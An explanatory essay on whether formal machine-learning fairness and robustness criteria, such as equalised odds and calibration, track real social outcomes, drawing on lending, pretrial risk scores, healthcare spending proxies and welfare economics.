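# Do formal fairness and robustness criteria track the social outcomes people care about?

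## What the formal criteria measure and what society measures

Banks, courts, hospitals and welfare offices use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, who is jailed before trial, who receives extra medical care and whom an investigator visits. These models learn patterns from past records and give each new person a score. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have developed formal criteria for whether a model treats groups fairly or keeps working when its inputs change. These criteria are mathematical conditions on a model's inputs, outputs or errors that anyone with the right data can check. Social outcomes are measured conditions of people's lives, such as income, debt, health, employment or graduation, that a decision-maker hopes to improve. A lender can equalise an error rate across groups without reducing anyone's debt, so a better result on a formal criterion need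 not mean a better social outcome.

Upstart, a US platform, scores applicants for consumer loans using unusual data, including their education. In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, argued that lenders using such data could disadvantage graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed this, and the two sides, together with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax test the model. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of the firm's four reports, found no quantitative evidence that any input worked as a close stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age. It found some gaps in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, all below the size the firm treated as practically significant.

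The results for approvals were different. In the third report of its *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), Relman Colfax measured approvals with the adverse impact ratio, which is a protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. The ratio for Black applicants fell below the threshold of 0.90. Hispanic and female applicants were at a smaller disadvantage, and their ratios did not fall below the threshold.

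The model passed two tests and failed one, so somebody has to choose which of them counts as the fairness test. None of the three measures what happens to a borrower after the decision. A higher approval ratio would mean more loans for Black applicants, but it would not show whether those loans replaced more expensive debt or ended in default. Nobody could have checked these outcomes for refused applicants, because the training data covered only loans that Upstart had approved and the applicant had accepted. The CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, also treated some of these matters as separate. It required Upstart to test for adverse impact and for accuracy by group, and to test access to credit as well.

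According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency removed the "effects test" from its credit-discrimination regulation in April 2026 and stated that the underlying statute does not recognise liability for disparate impact (unequal effects without intent). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, gives the effective date as 21 July 2026 and says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency. An approval ratio of 0.85 may therefore carry less legal weight than it did in 2022, although it measures the same thing.

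### The fairness criteria

Most of the criteria are calculated from a table called the confusion matrix. Suppose a lender approves or refuses each applicant, and we know who would have repaid. Repayment is the label, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict.

| | Lender refuses | Lender approves |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant would default | true negative (TN) | false positive (FP) |
| Applicant would repay | false negative (FN) | true positive (TP) |

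A "positive" label can mark a good or a bad outcome. In lending, it means repayment. In a court's risk score, it means a new arrest, so a false positive is a person marked as high-risk who would not have been arrested again.

The criteria compare rates calculated from these cells. The base rate, p, is the share of a group who would repay, and the selection rate is the share whom the lender approves. The true positive rate, TPR = TP/(TP + FN), is the share of would-be repayers who get a loan. The false positive rate, FPR = FP/(FP + TN), is the share of would-be defaulters who get one. The positive predictive value, PPV = TP/(TP + FP), is the share of approved borrowers who repay.

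**Demographic parity** means equal selection rates across groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to it. First, a lender can meet it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages match. This can happen without malice when a group has little training data. Second, it rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ between groups, because approving exactly the people who would repay gives unequal selection rates.

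They proposed replacing it with **equalised odds**, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, and a looser version, **equal opportunity**, which requires only equal true positive rates. Under equal opportunity, people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. A perfect predictor meets both criteria, so they are aligned with the goal of more accurate prediction.

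**Predictive parity** means that PPV is equal across groups, so a "yes" is equally reliable in each. **Calibration within groups** applies to the score rather than the yes-or-no decision, and means that a given score corresponds to the same observed rate of the label in every group. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a particular cut-off, because PPV averages over everyone above the cut-off and one group may have more of its members far above it.

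A lender can deliberately discriminate using calibrated scores. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that wants to refuse minority applicants and scores everyone by neighbourhood alone, leaving out income and credit history. If majority and minority residents of each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated. The bank can then turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas, which is how illegal redlining worked.

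The last criterion, **exclusion of protected attributes**, restricts a model's inputs. Corbett-Davies and Goel write it as d(x) = d(x′), meaning that the decision d must be the same for any two people who differ only in attributes such as race or sex. Hardt and colleagues note that a model can usually reconstruct the missing attribute from other inputs. Exclusion can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Women commit fewer new violent crimes than men with similar records, so a score that omits sex overstates women's risk. Wisconsin, among others, adopted sex-specific tools for that reason.

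Every criterion here except exclusion needs only three columns of data: group, label, and score or decision. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious". They proved that two situations calling for different judgments about fairness can produce identical columns, so no oblivious criterion, including their own, can distinguish them. The columns also don't record how a loan affects the borrower.

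### Robustness criteria

Robustness criteria come in three main kinds. A model is stable under small input changes if its output stays the same whenever an input changes by less than a stated amount, such as a few pixels in an X-ray. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. A model is robust to distribution shift if its error stays under a stated bound for every shift in a specified family. It is robust for the worst-served group if its average error in that group, called the worst-group loss, is low. Like the fairness criteria, these are conditions on outputs and errors, and the methods that enforce them act only on those.

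### Why the fairness criteria conflict

One might hope to settle the choice among the fairness criteria by meeting all of them. Arithmetic usually prevents it.

Start with a group of N people and base rate p. The lender approves TPR × pN people who will repay. By the definition of PPV, for every repayer it approves, it also approves (1 − PPV)/PPV defaulters. Multiply these to get the number of false positives, divide by the (1 − p)N defaulters in the group, and N cancels:

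FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ (unless PPV is 1 or TPR is 0). Put 1,000 people in each group and set PPV and TPR to 0.8:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Repayers approved | 400 | 160 |
| Defaulters approved | 100 | 40 |
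| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

This lender meets equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails equalised odds and demographic parity. Suppose it raises group B's false positive rate to 20% while keeping the true positive rate at 80%. The two groups' error rates then match, but the lender approves 160 defaulters in group B instead of 40, and PPV there drops to 50%. Whether those 120 extra loans help the people who take them depends on how much default harms a borrower, which the table does not show.

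Chouldechova used this identity to explain the dispute over COMPAS, a reoffending score used by US courts, where the recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a parallel result for scores without a cut-off. It uses a stricter form of calibration within groups, in which each score equals the share of people with that score who have the positive label, so 30% of those who score 0.3 in either group have it. It also sets two balance conditions, which require that people with the positive label have the same average score in each group, and that people with the negative label do too. All three conditions hold together only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal.

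To see why, let x be the average score of the negatives and y that of the positives, the same in both groups. Under the stricter calibration, each score equals the rate of the label among the people who get it, so a group's average score equals its base rate, p. That gives (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so p must be too, unless x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, so relaxing the criteria slightly does not help much. The theorem applies to human judges who assign probabilities as well as to software.

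These results rule out combinations of criteria. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, showed that under two common conditions a model also fails individual criteria. The first condition is that people with the same score have the label at the same rate in both groups, and that this rate rises with the score. The second is the monotone likelihood ratio: the share of group A with a given score, divided by the share of group B with that score, never falls as the score rises. When both conditions hold, any single cut-off that neither approves nor refuses everybody gives the group with the higher base rate a higher selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate. A lender in this position could equalise true positive rates, as in the worked example, only by using a separate cut-off for each group.

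Camp also gives a lower bound on the gaps in error rates. With base rates of 50% and 20%, either group B's false negative rate is at least 2.5 times group A's, or group A's false positive rate is at least 1.6 times group B's. The likelihood-ratio condition does not seem unusual. Camp cites evidence for it in data on reoffending, loan approvals, police searches and law school admissions, and also finds it in the COMPAS scores.

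### Three senses of "track"

Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, called it "still an open question" whether any of these measures track what happens to people. The question is hard to answer partly because "track" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

*Improvement.* People who change a model to meet a criterion usually hope to make people better off. In one idealised setting, the link between criterion and outcome is exact. Chouldechova imagines a court that gives the maximum sentence to everyone above a risk cut-off and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap between two groups' average sentences is then the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences, multiplied by the difference in the groups' false positive rates. If the sentences are twelve months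 or none and the false positive rates are 15 percentage points apart, the gap is 1.8 months. Equalising the rates closes the gap, but the court could do this by jailing more people who would not reoffend in the group that had the lower rate.

Outside such a setting, formal criteria track social outcomes less closely. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical policing system that equalises false positives in patrol dispatches across regions. The system meets its specification, but minorities may still be over-policed because the number of dispatches has not fallen. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also identifies cases where supposedly fairness-enhancing constraints leave certain subgroups significantly worse off.

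A lender choosing between models needs to know whether the one that scores better on the criterion also leads to better outcomes. Relman Colfax searched through combinations of variables and settings for an alternative to Upstart's model with smaller approval gaps and similar accuracy. It found one that it thought would probably have been viable, but Upstart had updated its model by then. Relman Colfax reported in 2024 that the parties also never agreed on how close an alternative's accuracy had to be to the existing model's. Even if they had agreed, they would have ranked the models by approvals and accuracy. Checking whether that ranking matched one based on borrowers' later finances would require measuring those finances under several models, which is expensive, and I suspect few lenders would volunteer for it.

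A failed criterion is an unreliable warning that something is wrong, since Camp's theorem shows that unequal base rates alone are enough to produce the gaps. The gaps can also mislead about which group is being harmed. Camp describes a bank that holds Black borrowers to a much higher standard than white ones. The Black borrowers it accepts repay more often, so a repayment model tested on that bank's customers has a higher false negative rate for white borrowers, and an auditor might conclude that the white borrowers are the victims. A model can also pass despite discrimination, as with the redlining bank, whose score is calibrated. Camp concludes that where groups' risk distributions differ, the power of these metrics to quantify unfairness "seems extremely limited, if not non-existent", but rejects this as an excuse for not checking models for harm. Relman Colfax's practice is more modest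 and easier to defend. A ratio below 0.90 doesn't prove a violation, but it obliges the firm to look for a less discriminatory model.

### From label to outcome

Several steps separate a model's training data from a person's life, and a criterion can stop tracking the outcome at any of them. For a loan, the steps are as follows.

1. **Label.** The developer picks a recorded quantity to predict, such as repayment within three years.
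2. **Score.** The model turns what it knows about an applicant into an estimate of that label.
3. **Decision.** A rule turns the score into an action, most simply by approving everyone above a cut-off.
4. **Human action.** A loan officer follows the recommendation, overrides it or ignores it.
5. **Effect.** The loan changes the borrower's finances, for better or worse, compared with having no loan.
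6. **Population response.** Applicants, competitors and neighbourhoods adjust, and the next round of data comes from a changed population.

The fairness criteria defined above cover only the first three steps. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that stopping there is a category error, because fairness is a property of a court system or a labour market, not of a tool inside it. They call the failure to model the whole system the framing trap, and their example concerns the fourth step. A developer may guarantee that a risk tool keeps racial disparity under some percentage if the court uses the recommended thresholds, but judges do not consistently follow the recommendations. Suppose a tool flags 20% of harmless defendants in each of two groups, and a judge waives half of the flags in one group and none in the other. After the judge's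 decisions, 10% of harmless defendants in one group and 20% in the other remain flagged, even though the tool meets its criterion.

Selbst and colleagues use the term "portability trap" for a related problem with moving a model from one place to another. Engineers tend to describe a new setting as a distribution shift, a change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. But two courts can also differ in what people there regard as unfair, and no change in the distribution expresses that. People also can't choose between conflicting criteria by mathematics alone, because the harm from each kind of error depends on the setting. A false positive in a first sift of job applications gives the employer a little extra work, while a false negative ends an applicant's chances, but in pretrial detention a false positive keeps a person locked up.

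This critique is hard to act on, because a developer needs data on judges to model the judge. In Chouldechova's sentencing example, the calculation is simple once the human step is known, but she had to make substantial assumptions about that step.

For the last two steps, Nashed and colleagues turn to the Markov decision process, the standard model for sequences of decisions. Most fairness work treats each prediction as a separate event, but this model includes a transition function, which gives the probability that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state. A lender could use it to represent how a loan affects a borrower and how the borrower's position then affects the next application. But the designers have to supply those probabilities, and if they get them wrong, the system will pursue the policy that is best under the wrong probabilities. Nashed and colleagues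 think such mistakes are nearly impossible to find before the system is running among real people.

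## When the label is not the thing that matters

Every fairness test that uses a label depends on the choice of that label. A developer can only train a model on recorded data, and often the decision-maker cares about something that wasn't recorded. The developer then uses a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Hospitals have used medical spending in place of medical need, and courts use arrests of released defendants in place of the crimes they commit. Some proxy labels rest on officials' judgement, as in Amsterdam's model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate.

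A score can be calibrated within groups for the proxy label and still be biased for the outcome behind it. Let R be the score, A the group, Y the proxy label and H the need that Y stands in for. Calibration requires the expected label at each score to be the same in both groups:

E[Y | R = r, A = a] = E[Y | R = r, A = b]

A hospital that wants to treat equally ill patients alike needs the same equation with H in place of Y, and the first equation does not imply the second. Suppose patients in group a receive k(a) dollars of care per illness on average, and patients in group b receive k(b), whatever their score. Expected spending at each score is then k times expected illness. If the score is calibrated for spending, it follows that

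E[H | R = r, A = b] / E[H | R = r, A = a] = k(a) / k(b)

So if the hospital spends less per illness on group b, patients in group b are sicker at every score. Say the hospital offers extra care to everyone with predicted spending of $12,000 or more:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per illness | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| Illnesses at a predicted $12,000 | 6 | 8 |
| Predicted spending for a patient with 7 illnesses | $14,000 | $10,500 |
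| Extra care for that patient? | Yes | No |

This score predicts spending perfectly. More data or a better learning method would not help the patient in group B with seven illnesses, because the developer chose the wrong thing to predict.

### Spending as a proxy for medical need

US hospitals have used a commercial algorithm with this flaw to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores and later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme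 and asked primary care doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

The algorithm passed the calibration test for spending but failed it for health. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the 97th percentile of scores, however, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses do not explain the gap.

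The cause was lower spending on Black patients who were just as ill. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, the demands of work and child care, and distrust of doctors. They also cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

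The researchers simulated a ranking without the bias to estimate how many places in the programme it affected. They swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance, so a better model would probably not reach 46.5%.

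Doctors did little to correct the algorithm. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference chance could easily explain. If doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, 26.9% would have been Black.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

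| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The three models had fairly similar overall accuracy, so a developer who looked only at that might have picked any of them. Choosing total cost made some sense, since the programmes exist partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries also judged ten widely used tools by how well they predicted costs.

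The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million insured patients, and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 the researchers hoped to include an improved label in a future version of the product. Their paper does not report any hospital using one, and the trial did not follow patients to see whether a different ranking made anyone healthier.

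*The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) applies the same remedy to undiagnosed illness. It compares a model trained on recorded diagnoses with one trained on laboratory measurements, each of which selected 10% of participants for testing. The first model selected 32% of the non-white participants who had undiagnosed diabetes, and the second selected 89%. Both models selected the same share of the white participants who had undiagnosed diabetes.

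With the better label, the model caught more cases mainly by giving non-white participants a larger share of the same number of tests. It selected 74% of the non-white participants who had no recorded diagnosis, up from 26%. Under either label, only about 3% of those it selected had diabetes, barely more than the 2.6% among non-white participants generally. This may be a good trade for a blood test, which is cheap and nearly harmless, but it would be much harder to defend if the model were selecting people for fraud investigations.

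If no better label exists, a developer can restrict the model's inputs instead. Someone's neighbourhood may predict arrest only because police patrol it heavily, so a model without that input could be worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crimes. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) takes this idea further by having experts write down criteria that bear on the real outcome and basing the model's predictions on those criteria. This method relies on the experts' judgement, which may also be biased.

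### Arrests as a proxy for crime

Courts have no laboratory test to fall back on. COMPAS, the reoffending score, is meant to predict new offences within two years, but its developers could learn of those offences only through arrests. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, describe the resulting error with a simple equation. If police miss a share γ of the reoffenders with a given score in a given group, then

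rearrest rate = (1 − γ) × reoffending rate

The equation assumes that police never arrest an innocent person, which the paper describes as implausible. Suppose defendants in groups A and B have scores that correspond to a 30% chance of rearrest. If police catch 60% of reoffenders in group A and 50% in group B, the true reoffending rates are 50% and 60%. The score is calibrated for rearrest, but it doesn't show group B's higher risk of reoffending.

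That group differs from crime to crime. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although police arrest Black Americans for drug offences more than twice as often.

For violent crime, the gap can be in the opposite direction. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents with one victim and one offender that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was wide for aggravated assault (62% against 44%) and robbery (36% against 19%), and small for murder (73% against 67%) and rape (27% against 25%).

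Much of this gap came from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 89% of offenders in recorded simple assaults were Black, and police made an arrest in 26% of cases. In the Nashville area, 57% of offenders were Black and the arrest rate was 54%. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police cooperate less. Their data leave out unreported crimes and cannot identify wrongful arrests, so they do not show that policing as a whole favours Black people. But they undermine the common assumption that arrests for violent crime are a nearly unbiased label, and they suggest that no single correction for race would suit both Memphis and Nashville.

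### Does a fairness constraint cost public safety?

A common objection to fairness constraints in criminal justice is that they lead courts to release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that this objection relies on counts of arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more often than others for the same conduct, a model trained on arrests overstates their risk. A constraint that lowers their scores may make the model better at predicting crimes, even though it will make it worse at predicting arrests. They argue that the constraint does not reduce public safety as long as its correction is no larger than roughly the size of the bias in arrests.

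Suppose police rearrest 40% of Black defendants and 30% of others, but would rearrest 36% and 30% without bias. A constraint that lowers Black defendants' estimated risk by 4 points removes this error. One that lowers it by 10 points to make the groups equal also hides a real 6-point difference, so a court will release some people whom an accurate score would have flagged. If there were no bias, the usual calculation of the constraint's harm would be correct. If bias had added 15 points to the Black rearrest rate, even making the groups equal would leave Black defendants' scores too high.

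Even a correction of the right average size can go to the wrong people. A fairness constraint typically changes decisions for defendants near the cut-off, but biased policing may have inflated the scores of other defendants, such as those with several drug arrests.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's own experiment suggests that demographic parity fails their condition. They trained a series of models on COMPAS data, then compared the most accurate one with one close to parity, using records of whom police rearrested within two years. Their counts give the following results:

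| | Most accurate model | Model close to parity |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants rated high-risk | 218 of 621 (35%) | 14 of 621 (2%) |
| Other defendants rated high-risk | 82 of 623 (13%) | 9 of 623 (1%) |
| Black defendants rated low-risk but later rearrested | 107 | 250 |
| Other defendants rated low-risk but later rearrested | 124 | 171 |

The second model came close to parity by rating almost everybody low-risk, so a court would gain little from using it. The racial gap in high-risk ratings shrank by about 21 percentage points. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate that Black defendants' risk scores are 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people. Even if we generously treat those figures as percentage points of bias in arrests, the correction was larger than the bias. The constrained model also gave low-risk ratings to 47 more non-Black defendants whom police later rearrested,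 and bias against Black people is no reason to discount those rearrests.

Equalised odds, a looser constraint, comes closer to meeting the condition. When they pushed the models towards it, the gap in high-risk ratings fell from 26 points to 15. That 11-point correction is just below their range for the bias, so it would qualify on the same generous reading.

But the estimate is weak support for either conclusion. It measures the effect of race on risk scores, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai concede that it is not conclusive proof of bias in arrests. They describe the comparison as controlling for criminal history, yet the variables in their appendix do not include prior arrests. Part of the gap may therefore reflect defendants' records, which may also be a product of biased policing. And if a court cares mainly about violent crime, the data from the 16 states raise the possibility that a constraint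 would correct in the wrong direction. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that a model can get worse at predicting arrests without making the public less safe, but they have not shown that a constraint would do no harm to public safety.

### Measuring a bias that nobody can observe

When the size of the bias is unknown, researchers can calculate how large it would have to be to overturn a finding. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova did this for COMPAS, which appears calibrated by race when the label is rearrest. They supposed that police had missed some white reoffenders but no Black ones. If these hidden reoffenders made up 7% of white defendants, COMPAS could fail the calibration test whatever their scores were. In a second test, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough if they all scored 8 out of 10.

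Findings of bias are just as fragile. A score built for the study from Pennsylvania sentencing records failed the calibration test, but it could have passed if police had missed as few as 6.9% of white reoffenders. If Black and white defendants really reoffended equally often, the gaps in COMPAS's error rates would be larger in most of the scenarios considered, although one might expect them to disappear.

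*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) extends this approach to other fairness measures and other kinds of data error. The user states how likely the proxy is to differ from the true outcome, and the method calculates how much that could change the fairness measure. An auditor would then report a range, which may be too wide to show whether the model is fair by that measure.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes simulations in which researchers knew the true labels and changed positive ones to negative in a disadvantaged group. The group's true positive rate fell, and fairness suffered considerably more than when the researchers cut the group's share of the training data. Collecting more records about a group may therefore help less than recording its outcomes correctly.

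*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) shows that biased labels can badly mislead an auditor. The researchers deliberately corrupted some of the labels used for outlining objects in images. When they raised the level of corruption from 50% to 75% in a set of face images, the performance gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% as measured against the corrupted labels, but the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. With another type of corruption, the measured gap was about five times the true one, so a developer who tried to close it could have created a new bias.

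The same paper offers an audit that needs only the corrupted labels. It estimates how common label errors are, whether they are concentrated in one group, and their direction. This is plausible for images, where a bad outline conflicts with the visible object. But a court file shows no such conflict when police never discovered a crime, so the audit would probably not work for arrests.

For cases like that, the developer has to make an assumption. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) lets the developer state it explicitly. The developer specifies how likely it is that a truly positive case has a negative label, or the reverse, and the program treats the recorded label as a distorted version of an unobserved fair one. Other people can then inspect and dispute the assumption, which is harder when it is implicit in the choice of label. The developer still needs a source for the probabilities. Fogliato,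 G'Sell and Chouldechova suggest looking outside the arrest data, to surveys that ask people about crimes they have committed and to research on wrongful arrests and convictions.

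## What equalising rates does to people's welfare

Suppose a lender has solved the problem of the label and knows exactly what it wants to predict. Equalising a rate across groups can still make people worse off, because a gap between two rates closes whichever of them changes. Take 500 people in group A and 200 in group B who would repay a loan. The lender approves 80% of them in group A and 60% in group B, so it fails equal opportunity. It has several ways to pass:

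| | Repayers approved, group A | Repayers approved, group B | Gap | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 400 (80%) | 120 (60%) | 20 points | 520 |
| Approve more in B | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) | 0 | 560 |
| Meet in the middle | 350 (70%) | 140 (70%) | 0 | 490 |
| Reject more in A | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) | 0 | 420 |
| Reject everyone | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 | 0 |

All four changes satisfy equal opportunity perfectly. If the lender rejects more people in group A, 100 creditworthy applicants lose their loans and nobody in group B gains one.

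### Levelling down

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use "levelling down" to mean making one group worse off to shrink a gap between groups, without helping the other group. They imagine a tool that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developer can first relabel some borderline Black patients as high-risk. This finds more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans, and at some point there are too many false alarms to accept. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by relabelling some white patients as low-risk. The tool then misses more cancers in white patients without finding any more in Black patients.

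Few developers would do this on purpose, but they usually look for the most accurate model that meets the criterion, and changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy the least. Rejecting an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.10, while approving one with a 30% chance lowers it by 0.40. So once the lender has approved the borderline applicants in group B, it loses less accuracy by rejecting borderline applicants in group A than by approving applicants in group B who are less likely to repay. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and others that, for a well-calibrated model, adjusting both groups in this way is the most accurate way to reach parity.

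They also found the pattern in examples from two popular toolkits for enforcing fairness criteria. They ran Fairlearn's introductory example on the Adult dataset, US census records used to test predictions of high income. They changed the example slightly so that the model could tell the groups apart, then enforced demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates in turn. Each time, the gap closed partly because the better-served group's rate fell. An example from IBM's AI Fairness 360, run on German credit data, gave the same result.

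A falling rate does not prove that the loss was avoidable, so Mittelstadt and colleagues tried setting a minimum rate for every group in the Adult data instead of requiring equal rates. This raised women's rate of positive predictions to match men's without lowering men's, so parity had not required the loss. However, accuracy fell, and they measured the rates on the same data that they had used to fit the model. The test was also easy, because a model can predict high incomes for any number of people. An employer with ten vacancies can't hire more women without hiring fewer men. In that case one group can gain only if the other loses, so the objection about levelling down doesn't apply.

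Equalising rates sometimes makes every group worse off. In a 2022 computer vision study described by Mittelstadt and colleagues, Zietlow and colleagues found that most methods improved equal opportunity by lowering the average true positive rate in every group. Fairness reports tend to give only the difference between groups, so their readers would not notice the loss. Publishing each group's rate before and after the change would take little extra work and would show which groups had lost.

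### The welfare weights behind a set of predictions

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, put the problem in more general terms. They treat each prediction as an allocation: a positive prediction gives someone a good, such as a loan, and a negative one withholds it. They can then compare a model with the social planner of welfare economics, who shares out a limited good to maximise

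W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here uᵢ is person i's utility, or how well off that person is, and wᵢ is the weight society gives that utility. A planner who counts everyone equally sets each weight to 1/n. A planner who cares only about the worst-off person gives that person a weight of 1 and everyone else 0.

A planner normally starts with the weights and works out the allocation. Hu and Chen do the reverse. Let mᵢ be the utility that person i would gain from a little more of the good. At the planner's best allocation, moving a little of the good from one person to another cannot raise W, so wᵢmᵢ must be the same for everyone. It follows that

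wᵢ = k/mᵢ

where k is a constant that depends on how much of the good there is. For any set of predictions, then, there are weights that would make it the planner's best choice. The people who would gain most from a little more have the lowest implied weights.

When a decision is yes or no, mᵢ is person i's whole gain from a yes, and the decision only limits what the welfare weights can be. Suppose a lender has money for one loan. It approves an applicant who would gain 1 unit of utility and rejects one who would gain 3. A planner would make the same choice only if the approved applicant's welfare counted at least three times as much as the rejected applicant's.

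The lender never chose that ratio and might be embarrassed by it. It could also dispute the calculation, which depends on an estimate of what the loan is worth to each applicant. Still, it is easier to argue about whether one applicant should count three times as much as another than to argue about a false negative rate. Economists have estimated the weights implied by existing taxes and surveyed people about which weights they prefer, so the lender's ratio can be compared with both.

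Going from the planner's allocation to a model is harder, because there may be no model of the chosen type that produces it. For models that separate people with a straight line or a flat plane, Hu and Chen give an algorithm that lists every achievable set of predictions. Its running time is proportional to nᵈd for n people and d features. With 1,000 people and ten features, that is about 10³¹ steps, so the algorithm is practical only for very small problems.

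A developer who deliberately chooses how much weight to give each group's errors may still in effect apply different weights, favouring one group more than intended. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study a single model that serves two groups and minimises a weighted average of their prediction errors. When the developer has to estimate the model from limited data, one group's error can rise while the other's falls, even if the weighted average hardly changes.

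### What happens when a developer tightens the constraint

Hu and Chen's main result concerns what happens to each group as a developer makes a fairness constraint stricter. They use a support vector machine, a standard method that draws a boundary between positive and negative cases and tries to leave a wide margin on both sides. Each person gets a score, sᵢ, which is positive on the approved side of the boundary. Let zᵢ be 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, and let z̄ be its average. The fairness constraint is

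|(1/n) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)sᵢ| ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the covariance between group membership and score, and ε is the most covariance the developer will accept. When ε is zero, the two groups must have the same average score. The constraint is a mathematically convenient proxy for demographic parity but doesn't guarantee it, because groups with equal average scores can still have different selection rates.

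Hu and Chen measure each group's welfare by the share of its members who get a positive prediction. They assume that a positive prediction always benefits the recipient, which is not true of a borrower who later defaults.

Suppose the developer lowers ε slightly. If the boundary shifts without passing anyone, every applicant gets the same decision as before, but the developer is left with a model that fits its training data less well. If the developer keeps lowering ε, the boundary eventually passes someone, and sometimes that person's decision changes from yes to no. One group's welfare then falls, the other group's stays the same, and the model's fit gets worse. The stricter model is now Pareto dominated, which means that another option, here the looser model, would make someone better off and no one worse off.

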